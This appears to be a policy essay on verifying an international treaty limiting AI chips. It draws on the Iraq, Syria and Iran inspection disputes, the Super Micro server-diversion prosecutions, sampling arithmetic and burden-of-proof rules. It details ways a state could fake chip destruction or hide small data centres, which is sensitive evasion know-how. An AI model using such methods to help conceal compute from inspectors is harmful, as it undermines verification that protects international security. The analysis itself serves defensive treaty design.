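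On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, for example to make a weapon. Grossi was not accusing Iran of diversion, but he could not rule it out. The agency had also lost track of nearly 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

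Inspectors had also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The plant matters because the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and Iran would need a working one to raise its uranium from 60 to 90 percent.

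Grossi proposed that Iran restore inspections step by step. Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances" but did not rule out all cooperation. It argued that it had no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack it. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that the IAEA's board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September. If so, the Council again has to decide what to do about material that a state will not account for.

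### What Iran's refusal is worth as evidence

Iraq destroyed its own evidence, in breach of the Security Council's terms, whereas foreign bombing interrupted the record of Iran's uranium. It would be unfair to blame Iran for that gap, but Iran is responsible for refusing to let inspectors look, and it still knows things that nobody else does, such as whether it moved the uranium before the strikes.

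Iran's refusal to submit a special report is nevertheless weak evidence that it is building a bomb. The report would list where the uranium is, and two governments that have bombed Iran would want that list. Iran has accused them of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and both wars followed IAEA findings. The United States has also offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy.

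Suppose Iran would refuse 95 percent of the time if it had diverted the uranium and 85 percent of the time if the uranium were still under the rubble. After a refusal, someone who began with even odds should be only 53 percent sure that Iran had diverted it. Satellite images of vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels, which Weiss mentions, are similarly weak evidence, because Iran would need vehicles to protect the uranium as well as to remove it.

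None of this reassures a country that fears an Iranian bomb. The agency cannot give an assurance about uranium it has not seen, even if Iran's reasons for hiding it are understandable.

If inspectors return, they will have an advantage they lacked in Iraq. Bombs can bury or scatter uranium but not destroy it, so there should be material to dig up and weigh. The old total also limits how much of the declared stock can be missing. But the amount recovered may still not match that total. If inspectors recovered 400 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium, the remaining 40.9 would be almost enough for one bomb by Grossi's estimate. Some of it might have leaked from broken containers into the rubble, and inspectors would have to decide how large a loss from leakage to accept.

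### How often gaps hide real stocks

| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Syria, from 2013 | Iran, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | Weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed or lost, and records of them | Weapons, chemicals and sites that Syria had apparently left out of its declaration | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and a larger amount enriched less |
| Who had to explain it | Iraq | Assad's government, then its successor | Iran |
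| What the inspecting body concluded | Many items were unaccounted for, which did not mean they existed | The declaration was not accurate and complete | It could not conclude that there had been no diversion |
| What proved true | Iraq had destroyed nearly all of the weapons, mostly in 1991 | Syria had hidden munitions and a production facility; the full extent is unknown | Unknown as of November 2026 |

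Only Iraq and Syria have outcomes that anyone can count, and they point in opposite directions. Let $r$ be the share of such disputes in which the state is hiding a substantial stock. If the two cases are independent, the chance of getting exactly one hider out of two is

$$2r(1 - r).$$

The chance that exactly one of two such states is hiding something is 50 percent if half of all such states are, and 18 percent if either a tenth or nine tenths are. The two outcomes are therefore compatible with almost any rate of hiding, and Iran's case doesn't help narrow it until someone finds the uranium.

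More cases like these might not help much, because they are not a random sample. People remember Iraq and Syria because the disputes were long and ended in public searches. Inspectors settle many smaller discrepancies without anyone writing about them, and even the long effort to account for South Africa's uranium never became a crisis. The truth about Iraq and Syria also came out only after their governments had fallen. A government that stays in power can keep its files closed, so its case may never be counted.

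The count also depends on the definition of a hidden stock. Iraq had some old shells and seed cultures, so a very strict observer could say it had a hidden stock too. Syria's munitions were declared empty, and a lenient observer might wait for a large quantity of nerve agent before calling the suspicions confirmed. Counting open issues instead of states would give a different result, since finding a few dozen bombs may explain only one of Syria's 19 unresolved issues.

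Syria and Iraq together show that a gap cannot be presumed to mean either hidden weapons or bad bookkeeping. They also suggest looking for evidence beyond the gap. Syria was blamed for sarin attacks after its declared stock had left the country, while UNMOVIC searched Iraq for months with good access and found no sign of a continuing programme. But the telling evidence is easy to pick out once the answer is known. Unlike Iraq in 2003, Syria was also fighting a civil war in which its government had an immediate use for chemical weapons. Two cases are too few to show how much that difference mattered.

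## What a state can show when chips are destroyed, lost or broken

If chips went missing under a treaty, inspectors would have to judge the state's explanation, and some explanations are much easier to check than others. A shredded chip leaves pieces that inspectors can examine, while a chip that went down with a cargo ship leaves little except paperwork. Unlike a shredded chip, a stolen one can still be used to train models if the thief sells it to a developer. Proof of a theft would therefore show that the government had told the truth, but not that the computing capacity was gone.

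### Chips that no longer work

A state can best prove that a chip has been destroyed by destroying it in front of inspectors. They would pick the serial number from the register, confirm that the device on the table was that chip, watch a machine shred it and keep some of the fragments. The best opportunity to cheat comes before the shredding, when the state could substitute a replica or a cheaper chip with a copied label. A technician could also remove the processor from its circuit board and present only the board, so inspectors would need to see the processor itself.

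Inspectors could identify a working chip electronically. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to prove where they are, and they warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A similar key could show inspectors which chip they are examining, and a replica without the key would fail the test. A genuine chip that no longer switches on would also fail, so inspectors could use this test before a state destroys working chips but would have to identify broken ones by their markings and parts.

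If the state destroyed the chips earlier with nobody watching, it might still have fragments, photographs and invoices from a recycling company. The fragments can show that somebody shredded chips of a certain model, but perhaps not which ones or how many. A state could shred 500 chips and claim that the pieces came from 700. Weighing the pieces would expose this, unless the state had mixed in scrap from other electronics.

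Chips that fail in ordinary use usually leave more records, and people outside the government hold some of them. The operator has error logs and repair requests, and the manufacturer knows which chips its customers returned under warranty. If the state declared a chip scrapped in March but the manufacturer received it for repair in June, the declaration was false.

The electricity supplier knows how much power the data centre used. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of where the enforcement of AI agreements might fail. That is about a kilowatt per chip, so if 1,000 chips failed in March and nobody replaced them, the site's consumption should have fallen by about a megawatt. But the fall would be the same if the operator had removed 1,000 working chips.

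### Chips that the state no longer has

A building fire can ruin a chip without making it disappear. Silicon melts at about 1,400 degrees Celsius, hotter than most such fires, so inspectors should find metal and silicon in the ashes, though the heat may have burned off the serial numbers. The fire brigade and the insurer would also have written reports. To fake the loss, a state could move its working chips out, fill the racks with dead ones and then start the fire. An insurer has a financial reason to look for this, unless the government owns it.

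Claims that chips were destroyed in war raise the same doubt as Iran's uranium. Satellite photographs can confirm that a missile hit a data centre, but not that the chips were still inside.

For a loss in transit, the state could produce customs forms, the carrier's documents and perhaps a report of containers lost overboard. These papers record what the sender declared, and the boxes may have held something else. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with the name of a nonexistent brand, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes a way to estimate a chip's location remotely from how long it takes to answer servers at known places, but this method offers little visibility while chips are in transit or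 in a warehouse, when they are easiest to divert.

Theft and unrecorded sales are the least reassuring explanations, because the chips probably still work. A police report shows only that someone reported a theft, and a dishonest official could file a false one. Bank transfers might identify a buyer, and the chips may turn up later. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over 74 servers that allegedly reached China through Japan and Indonesia, and that the authorities seized another 56. The accused include an Nvidia manager and two senior employees of Super Micro Computer, which made the servers. If the allegations are true, a treaty body could not assume that a manufacturer's records were independent of the people moving the chips.

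### Dummy servers and moved stickers

American prosecutors have described in detail how people can stage physical evidence. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun with diverting AI servers to China. The three allegedly used a company in Southeast Asia as the official buyer. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Super Micro is not a defendant.

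Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff with thousands of non-working replica servers, which they set out in rented warehouses after the real ones had gone to China. EconoTimes reports that the staff recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit. The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

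A court filing showed on 9 October 2026 that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). They include conspiracy to obstruct justice, and the indictment also accused him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager is still at large, so the charges against them remain allegations.

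If the prosecutors are right, the auditors learned almost nothing from their careful count, because they were counting replica servers with the right stickers. Switching on a few servers chosen at random would have exposed the replicas. Auditors could also have asked where the buyer meant to run so many machines. Servers of this type commonly hold eight chips, so 2,107 servers would need about 17 megawatts. The defendants apparently expected this question. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that they helped to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

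The defendants allegedly wanted auditors to believe that the servers were still in an approved place. A state hiding chips from a treaty body would want inspectors to believe that the chips no longer existed. Destruction may be easier to fake, because a crushed replica doesn't have to look as convincing as an intact one. Inspectors would need a laboratory to check that the fragments contained real processors and memory. Video would be a poor substitute for a visit because, Avellar warns, people can stage remote inspections or generate the footage with AI. The court records cover only deceptions that somebody discovered, so nobody can tell from them how often such deceptions succeed.

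### What older treaties require after an accident

Earlier arms control treaties had rules for accidental losses. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, normally by destroying them at agreed sites while the other side's inspectors watched. If a missile was destroyed in an accident or lost, the treaty's elimination protocol gave its owner 48 hours to notify the other side, which could then inspect the exact spot of the accident. The START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, also allowed a party to remove a missile from the count after an accidental loss or irreparable damage, once it had notified the other side.

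The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, requires a state to send a special report without delay if it believes it has lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit. The state must also report if an unexpected change, such as a broken container, has made unauthorised removal possible. It can enter an accidental loss or a theft in its accounts, but the entry does not establish what happened to the material. Safeguards on the material end if the agency determines that it has been used up, has been diluted beyond use or has become "practicably irrecoverable".

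The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest rules on destruction. States must destroy their weapons while inspectors watch, by a method that makes the chemicals essentially impossible to turn back into weapons. They may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. The convention makes an exception for some old weapons. A state need not declare those it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985, as long as they stay there.

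A chip treaty could borrow the prompt notice, the right to visit the site and the requirement that destruction be irreversible, but the numbers would be much harder to manage. The two INF parties destroyed 2,692 missiles in about three years, while a country with a million chips might report ten times as many broken chips in a single year. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. A chip in a crate emits nothing that inspectors could detect. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, unlike the older IAEA inspections that missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

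### Faults, dead chips and retired chips

Inspectors could compare the number of chips a state reports as scrapped with the number they would expect to fail. This requires a failure rate, but the best-known public figures count interruptions to training instead. In its 2024 report on training the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips, and attributed 58.7 percent of them to problems with the chips or their memory. That is about 246 faults, or about ten a year for every 100 chips.

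Most of these faults may not have destroyed a chip. Operators can often restart the server and keep using the chip, and they may send one that keeps causing trouble back to the manufacturer for repair. If inspectors counted ten faults per 100 chips as ten destroyed chips, the state could hide many working chips by claiming they had failed. Operators publish little about how many chips they throw away, so a treaty body would need to collect the figures itself, by model and age.

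Companies also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Large cloud companies commonly spread the cost of a server over five or six years. If chips left service at that age, a fleet of constant size would retire 17 to 20 percent of its chips a year, probably many more than break down. A state could truthfully report all the retired chips as taken out of service, although almost all of them could still train models. The treaty would have to require the state to destroy retired chips or keep them on the register, and define words like "scrapped".

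### Checking 30,000 scrapped chips

A state with 1,000,000 registered chips reports that 30,000 of them failed last year and that it scrapped them. Inspectors expected about 20,000 failures, because experience elsewhere suggests that 2 percent of such chips fail in a year (a figure assumed for this example). If chips failed independently, chance would normally move the total by only a few hundred in either direction, so it cannot explain the extra 10,000. A faulty production batch or poor cooling could explain them, or the state might have kept 10,000 working chips and reported them as scrapped.

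A total that matches the forecast would not be reassuring either. If only 1 percent of the state's chips had failed, the state could report 20,000 scrapped chips, keep 10,000 working ones and still match the forecast. The comparison is more useful when inspectors make it for each data centre. If one data centre reports losses of 9 percent while others with the same chip model and similar workloads report 2 percent, inspectors know which one to investigate.

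They can then examine the remains. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the list of 30,000, and the state has to produce the remains of those chips. If a share $f$ of the claims is false and every check is reliable, the chance that $n$ checks find at least one false claim is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If 5 percent of the claims are false, 59 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. The number of checks needed rises quickly when fewer claims are false. The table assumes that inspectors would not check the same chip twice.

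| False claims among the 30,000 | Share | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5% | 59 |
| 300 | 1% | 297 |
| 30 | 0.1% | about 2,850 |
| 16 | 0.05% | about 5,120 |

If all 59 checks pass, inspectors have good evidence that fewer than 1,500 claims are false, but the state could still have kept several hundred chips. How much that matters depends on the treaty. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which is why the table includes that number. To have a good chance of catching a violation that small, inspectors would have to examine about a sixth of all the remains.

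The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false claim they check. If good replicas fooled them one time in five, they would need 74 checks instead of 59. If the replicas fooled them every time, as apparently happened to the auditors who counted 2,107 servers, even examining all 30,000 would not expose the false claims. Genuine remains could also fail the check, perhaps because the serial number was illegible. If 1 percent did, a state that had hidden nothing would still have a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks. A single failed check should therefore lead to a closer examination before anyone accuses the state.

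### When nothing remains to sample

Now assume that the state kept the remains of 20,000 chips and says a smelter melted down the other 10,000 for their metals. Recyclers do this routinely, so the explanation is plausible. But a state that wanted to keep 1,500 working chips would include all of them in the 10,000 it says were melted down. Inspectors could then examine all 20,000 sets of remains and find nothing wrong.

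Inspectors would do slightly better to draw their sample from all 30,000 serial numbers. About 20 of the 59 chips they picked would have no remains, and on average three of those 20 would be among the hidden chips. But inspectors could not tell these three from the other 17. They would know only that a third of the claims could not be checked physically, which they could have learned from the state's own list.

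The remaining evidence would be documents, such as the smelter's invoices, delivery weights and payments. If checking these papers exposed one false claim in ten, inspectors would need to check them for about 200 of the 10,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of catching a false claim. That assumes the chance of detecting each forgery is independent of the others. If the same office forged all the papers with the smelter's help, the forgeries might all pass, much as repeated searches of ordinary buildings would all have missed weapons in a cellar inspectors didn't know about.

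A government that wants to be believed could avoid this problem by keeping the remains, which are small and cheap to store, until inspectors have sampled them. This would not help with chips that are stolen or lost at sea, but those should be a small part of the total in most years, and inspectors could investigate each case.

### Untraced owners and hidden data centres

Large numbers of existing chips already have no publicly known owner. Using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. (They call the unit "chips". If the underlying data are in H100-equivalents, the number of physical chips would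 be different, because one newer chip can count as several.)

A chip can have an untraced owner without being hidden, just as an Iraqi bomb could be unaccounted for without still existing. A university or small cloud company that bought 500 chips may never have announced it, and a reseller may have records that researchers have not seen. Some of the 20.2 million may also have broken down. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the remainder could be traced with more effort, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

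The limit is not very firm, because a chip with a known owner can still be hidden. In the Super Micro case, the servers had a named buyer in Southeast Asia, but prosecutors say many of them were in China. Even when the owner is known, the chip's location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the chips, about 3 million, although it looked only for large sites.

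Inspectors who doubted a state's account could search for the building where the missing chips might be running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate task from checking known data centres, and its definition includes chips scattered over many sites. The search is manageable for large facilities, because a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts. The four it missed used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

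Smaller sites look ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Electricity records are also less useful, because such a container uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its data centres, nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They add that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

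They also argue that if a treaty tracked all new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only when the treaty began. False scrapping claims would undermine this, because each would take a working chip off the register years after that search. If developers can spread a training run across many small sites, the state would not need to put these chips in one building.

People who worked at a hidden site might reveal it. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their main verification methods, but note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A few technicians could run a container of chips, so there might be nobody willing to talk.

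How much an unsuccessful search should reassure other governments therefore depends on how many chips are missing. An observer might think there is a 20 percent chance that the state kept all 30,000 chips and is running them in one place. The chips would need about 30 megawatts, and if a search would miss such a site only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower the observer's estimate to about 2 percent. If the observer instead suspects that the state kept 1,500 chips in several small buildings, and a search would miss them 95 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate only from 20 to 19 percent.

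## Who should bear the burden for missing chips

Inspectors may be unable to confirm a state's account of its missing chips or to find the chips running, so a treaty would need a rule for chips that remain in doubt. The rule could put the burden of proof on the owner state, meaning the state that had to declare the chips, even if a company owned them. It could instead put the burden on anyone who accuses that state of keeping the chips. It could also divide the burden, requiring specified evidence from each side and counting chips in doubt towards a limit but not as a violation.

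One published draft treaty puts the burden of proof for broken chips on the state that owns them and some of the burden for accusations on the accuser. The divided rule described below draws on the experience in Iraq and does not come from a published proposal.

### The owner state

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's arithmetic steps). Chip clusters with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. Each state would have 120 days to gather these clusters and submit a register of their chips, with locations, types, quantities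 and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days.

Under Article V(7) of the draft, broken or surplus chips continue to count as functional until the treaty's technical body arranges certification of their destruction, and states may not destroy chips without oversight. A state that destroyed chips in secret, as Iraq did with its missiles in 1991, would break the treaty and still have the chips on its register.

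In the earlier example, a state with 1,000,000 registered chips reports that it scrapped 30,000. It kept the remains of 20,000 and says a smelter melted down the other 10,000. Under Article V(7), all 30,000 would still count as functional. Inspectors might agree to certify the 20,000 after examining the remains, but they would have nothing to examine for the rest. Article V contains no procedure for certifying destruction after the fact, so on a strict reading the melted chips would count as functional permanently, even if the state was telling the truth. Iraq had the same problem under Resolution 687, because it had already destroyed missiles without supervision and could not destroy them again.

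Scher and colleagues leave the details of certification to an annex, which could correct this. Article V(7) also does not mention stolen chips or chips lost in a shipwreck. A treaty could presume that those work too, but this would go beyond the published draft.

There are good reasons to put this burden on the owner state. It usually has the best evidence and can preserve it cheaply. A state that scraps 30,000 chips a year could store them and shred about 7,500 in front of inspectors each time it updates its register, while other governments might have to search a whole country for a few container-sized data centres. It would also do little harm by itself if the treaty body mistakenly counted some dead chips as live.

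But no state can fully prove that it has no hidden chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but it will struggle to prove that it lacks one, or that no secret team is working on one. Similarly, it can show inspectors 970,000 chips but cannot show them that it does not have another 30,000.

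Harack and colleagues see a partial remedy in the limited supply of computing power. The more of the known supply inspectors can account for, the less can remain for prohibited work. Let $T$ be the number of chips known to have reached the state, $A$ the number that inspectors have accounted for, and $S$ the number that the state made or imported secretly. The number of hidden chips, $H$, then has an upper limit:

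$$H \leq T - A + S.$$

If inspectors find 970,000 chips and accept the remains of another 20,000, the state can be hiding at most 10,000 registered chips. The weak point is $S$. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret production would make an account based only on known chips misleading. They add that money and skilled people committed to known production are not available for secret production, so other states could still make a rough estimate.

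### The accuser

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require some evidence from accusers. Under Article X, states could carry out a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice, if they had "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Article XII would let a state use sabotage or military force as a last resort if there was "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or was about to. The draft does not define "credible", so governments could disagree about the standard of proof, as they did over Iraq.

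Missing chips alone would not seem to meet the test for using force. But under Article II, unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government in a hurry might reason that the missing chips count as functional, so the state must be training AI with them and must be aiming for superintelligence. Nothing in the draft supports the inference that the state is training AI, since even if it kept the chips, it could be storing them unused.

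A stricter rule would require the accuser to prove that the state kept the chips, and would remove them from the register if the accuser couldn't. This would protect an honest state from being punished because a smelter lost the invoices for scrapped chips. The rule is most attractive when the accuser wants to use force, because bombing another country's data centres by mistake could start a war.

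As a general rule for missing chips, however, it would reward states for destroying evidence. The 10,000 melted chips would come off the register because nobody could examine them. A state that wanted to keep 1,500 working chips would have a strong incentive to melt down thousands of others and discard the paperwork. Assad's government in Syria would also have benefited from such a rule.

A state that suspects a violation might also be unwilling to accuse the violator. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They write that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the violator. They propose inspections triggered automatically by unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation.

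The draft treaty would require an Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Even with approval, inspectors could make at most 20 such visits a year to any one country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power that 100 H100s need. If the accused country had 1,000 of them, 20 visits would cover 2 percent. The accuser would need good leads, and its intelligence agencies might not want to reveal how they got them.

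### A divided burden

A treaty could instead give each side a task that it is able to perform:

1. The owner state reports a loss promptly and hands over the evidence that it has or should have, such as serial numbers, error logs and remains.
2. The treaty body has a fixed time, say 90 days, to accept the account or give specific reasons for rejecting it, such as a failed check or a record that contradicts it.
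3. Chips without an accepted account stay on the register as unresolved and count towards a limit that the parties set in advance.
4. If the state exceeds the limit, it faces extra inspections and has to switch off some of its other chips. The treaty body can find a violation only if it has positive evidence, such as a forged certificate, a hidden site or a refusal to hand over records that the state has.

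This would fill two gaps in the rules for Iraq, which never included an approved list of tasks or a set limit on how much could stay unresolved. The draft treaty already contains part of the first step, since it would give a state five days to clarify a concern another state raises about its compliance.

Suppose inspectors accept the remains of 20,000 chips. The smelter's weights and payments support the state's account for 6,000 of the 10,000 chips reported as melted, but provide no reliable evidence about the other 4,000. If the limit is 5,000 unresolved chips, the state faces no further consequences. If another 3,000 chips remain unresolved the next year, the total rises to 7,000, and the state must switch off 2,000 monitored chips until it settles enough of the old cases. The limit must apply to the running total, because otherwise a state could hide 4,000 chips every year.

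Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 2,000 would have cost about $62.5 million. An honest state could accept this as the cost of poor record-keeping, and it would be far cheaper than sanctions or an air strike. A dishonest state might pay it gladly, because it could use hidden chips for training that inspectors would stop at a monitored site. It could also treat the limit as permission to hide 5,000 chips. The rule would therefore cap the number of chips in doubt, but other governments would still have to look for them.

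The size of the limit would be a political decision. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government had chosen its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, rather than deriving it from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

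Daley expects a similar argument over AI, in which opponents present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Fixing the limit in the treaty would make it harder for them to demand a stricter one each time some chips went missing. Requiring a government to give specific reasons for a rejection would also help, although it might have to reveal a secret source to do so. For sensitive tests of verification methods, Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel that publishes its conclusions but protects its methods. A similar panel could hear evidence about missing chips.

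### Losses before and after an agreement

A fair rule also has to account for whether the owner could have kept proof. Before a treaty exists, a university that throws out 500 old chips has no duty to record their serial numbers or save the pieces. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a census of existing chips to start from chip makers' records and any government registers. They think the census could probably reduce unaccounted-for computing capacity to a level comparable with other minor sources, such as consumer chips.

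The census would still leave some chips unaccounted for. Suppose the makers' records show that 1,060,000 chips reached the country, but officials can find only 1,000,000. Some of the missing 60,000 may have broken, and resellers may have sent others abroad. Most honest owners would probably have no proof of such losses, so its absence would be only weak evidence that the state was hiding chips. The treaty body could record the gap as an initial uncertainty and investigate it without presuming that the chips still work.

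A lenient rule for old losses would tempt governments to hide chips just before signing and report them as lost. A government could move 20,000 chips to a secret site a month before the treaty took effect and claim that their owners had scrapped them years earlier. States could reduce this risk by agreeing to keep records from the day negotiations begin. They could also give each other a year to correct their first registers without punishment. A state that finds 800 forgotten chips in a warehouse should have a reason to report them, unlike Iraq's officials, who had learned that an honest correction led to more demands.

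Once the treaty is in force, the owner state has much less excuse for missing evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at manufacture and recording its owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. Under such a system, a state could prove most honest losses, so it would be much more reasonable to count doubt against the state when proof is missing.

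Some losses would still leave little proof. Inspectors would not be there to see a theft, but the state could report it quickly and let them examine the building. Article XII of the draft also permits attacks on AI hardware, so a government could bomb a data centre, destroy the chips and their records, and then complain that the owner could not account for them. Any limit on unresolved chips should therefore exclude gaps that the accuser caused, at least if the owner lets inspectors examine the site.

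### Private owners and military sites

States would sign the treaty, but companies own many of the chips, and a government may not know what a company did with them. *Corfu Channel* suggests a reasonable middle course, in which the government would not be guilty merely because the chips were in its territory, but would have to investigate, question the company and report what it found.

National law could shift much of the burden to companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which the last recorded holder of a chip is responsible if someone diverts it. That gives each company a reason to check its buyers and carriers. But a heavy penalty might lead a company to conceal a theft from its own government, which would then unknowingly submit a false register. A company could also go bankrupt, leaving the state with missing chips and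 nobody to question.

Scher and colleagues would not require governments to take over the chips, so large data centres could stay in private hands under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger data centres and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Fewer companies would then have physical control of chips, leaving fewer places where chips could disappear.

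Military sites are a harder case, because a state may know where its chips are but refuse to say for a good reason, which is that an enemy who learned their location could attack them. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and use more automated monitoring. But if inspectors could not check these sites at all, a state could claim that any missing chip was at a secret base or had broken down there.

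Harack and colleagues discuss specialised hardware that would monitor chips while making them impossible to locate accurately. Until such hardware works reliably, a divided burden would offer a compromise. A state could keep a base closed, but the chips it claimed to have there would count as unresolved and use up part of its allowance. Nobody would treat the secrecy as proof of cheating. Daley warns that this kind of bargain can break down. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and its rivals respond by demanding even more access.

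### Rules for rivals

The Security Council imposed terms on Iraq after a war, and the governments that judged Iraq did not have to meet them. The United States and China would join a chip treaty only if each could accept the rules when its own chips went missing. This should make both more careful about presuming guilt. It would also make serious disputes hard to resolve, because under the draft the Executive Council could find a violation only by consensus, and the accused state might be one of its two members.

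If the Council could not agree, the broken chips would still count as functional on the register and the Council would not order an inspection. A state could still take military action under Article XII without the Council's prior approval, though the Council would review it. The two sides might therefore repeat the argument over resolution 1441 about whether a government may act on its own judgement when others are not convinced.

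Identical rules can also affect rivals differently. Suppose one country has 10 million chips and another has 1 million. If each may leave 0.1 percent of its chips unaccounted for, the first is allowed 10,000 missing chips and the second 1,000. If each is instead allowed 5,000 missing chips, the first has to keep records that are ten times as accurate. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total. Their argument supports a fixed number, which the country with more chips would probably resist.

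### Nine hours

The limit would be hard to set because a small percentage of a large stock is still a lot of chips. By the drafters' calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited $10^{24}$ FLOP, and they chose 16 as the limit for unmonitored clusters partly for this reason. Assume ideal scaling, so that twice as many chips finish in half the time. The time that $N$ H100s would need is then

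$$t = 2 \text{ years} \times \frac{16}{N}.$$

For 30,000 H100s this comes to about nine hours. The table applies the same formula to smaller losses from a stock of 1,000,000.

| Missing H100s | Share of the stock | Multiple of the 16-chip limit | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0016% | 1 | 2 years |
| 300 | 0.03% | 19 | 39 days |
| 1,500 | 0.15% | 94 | 8 days |
| 10,000 | 1% | 625 | 28 hours |
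| 30,000 | 3% | 1,875 | 9 hours |

If a treaty body accounted for 97 percent of the chips, the remaining 3 percent would still be 1,875 times the cluster limit of 16 chips. The body would have to account for more than 99.998 percent to bring the number in doubt down to that limit. Even the 5,000 unresolved chips allowed in the earlier example would be more than 300 times the limit.

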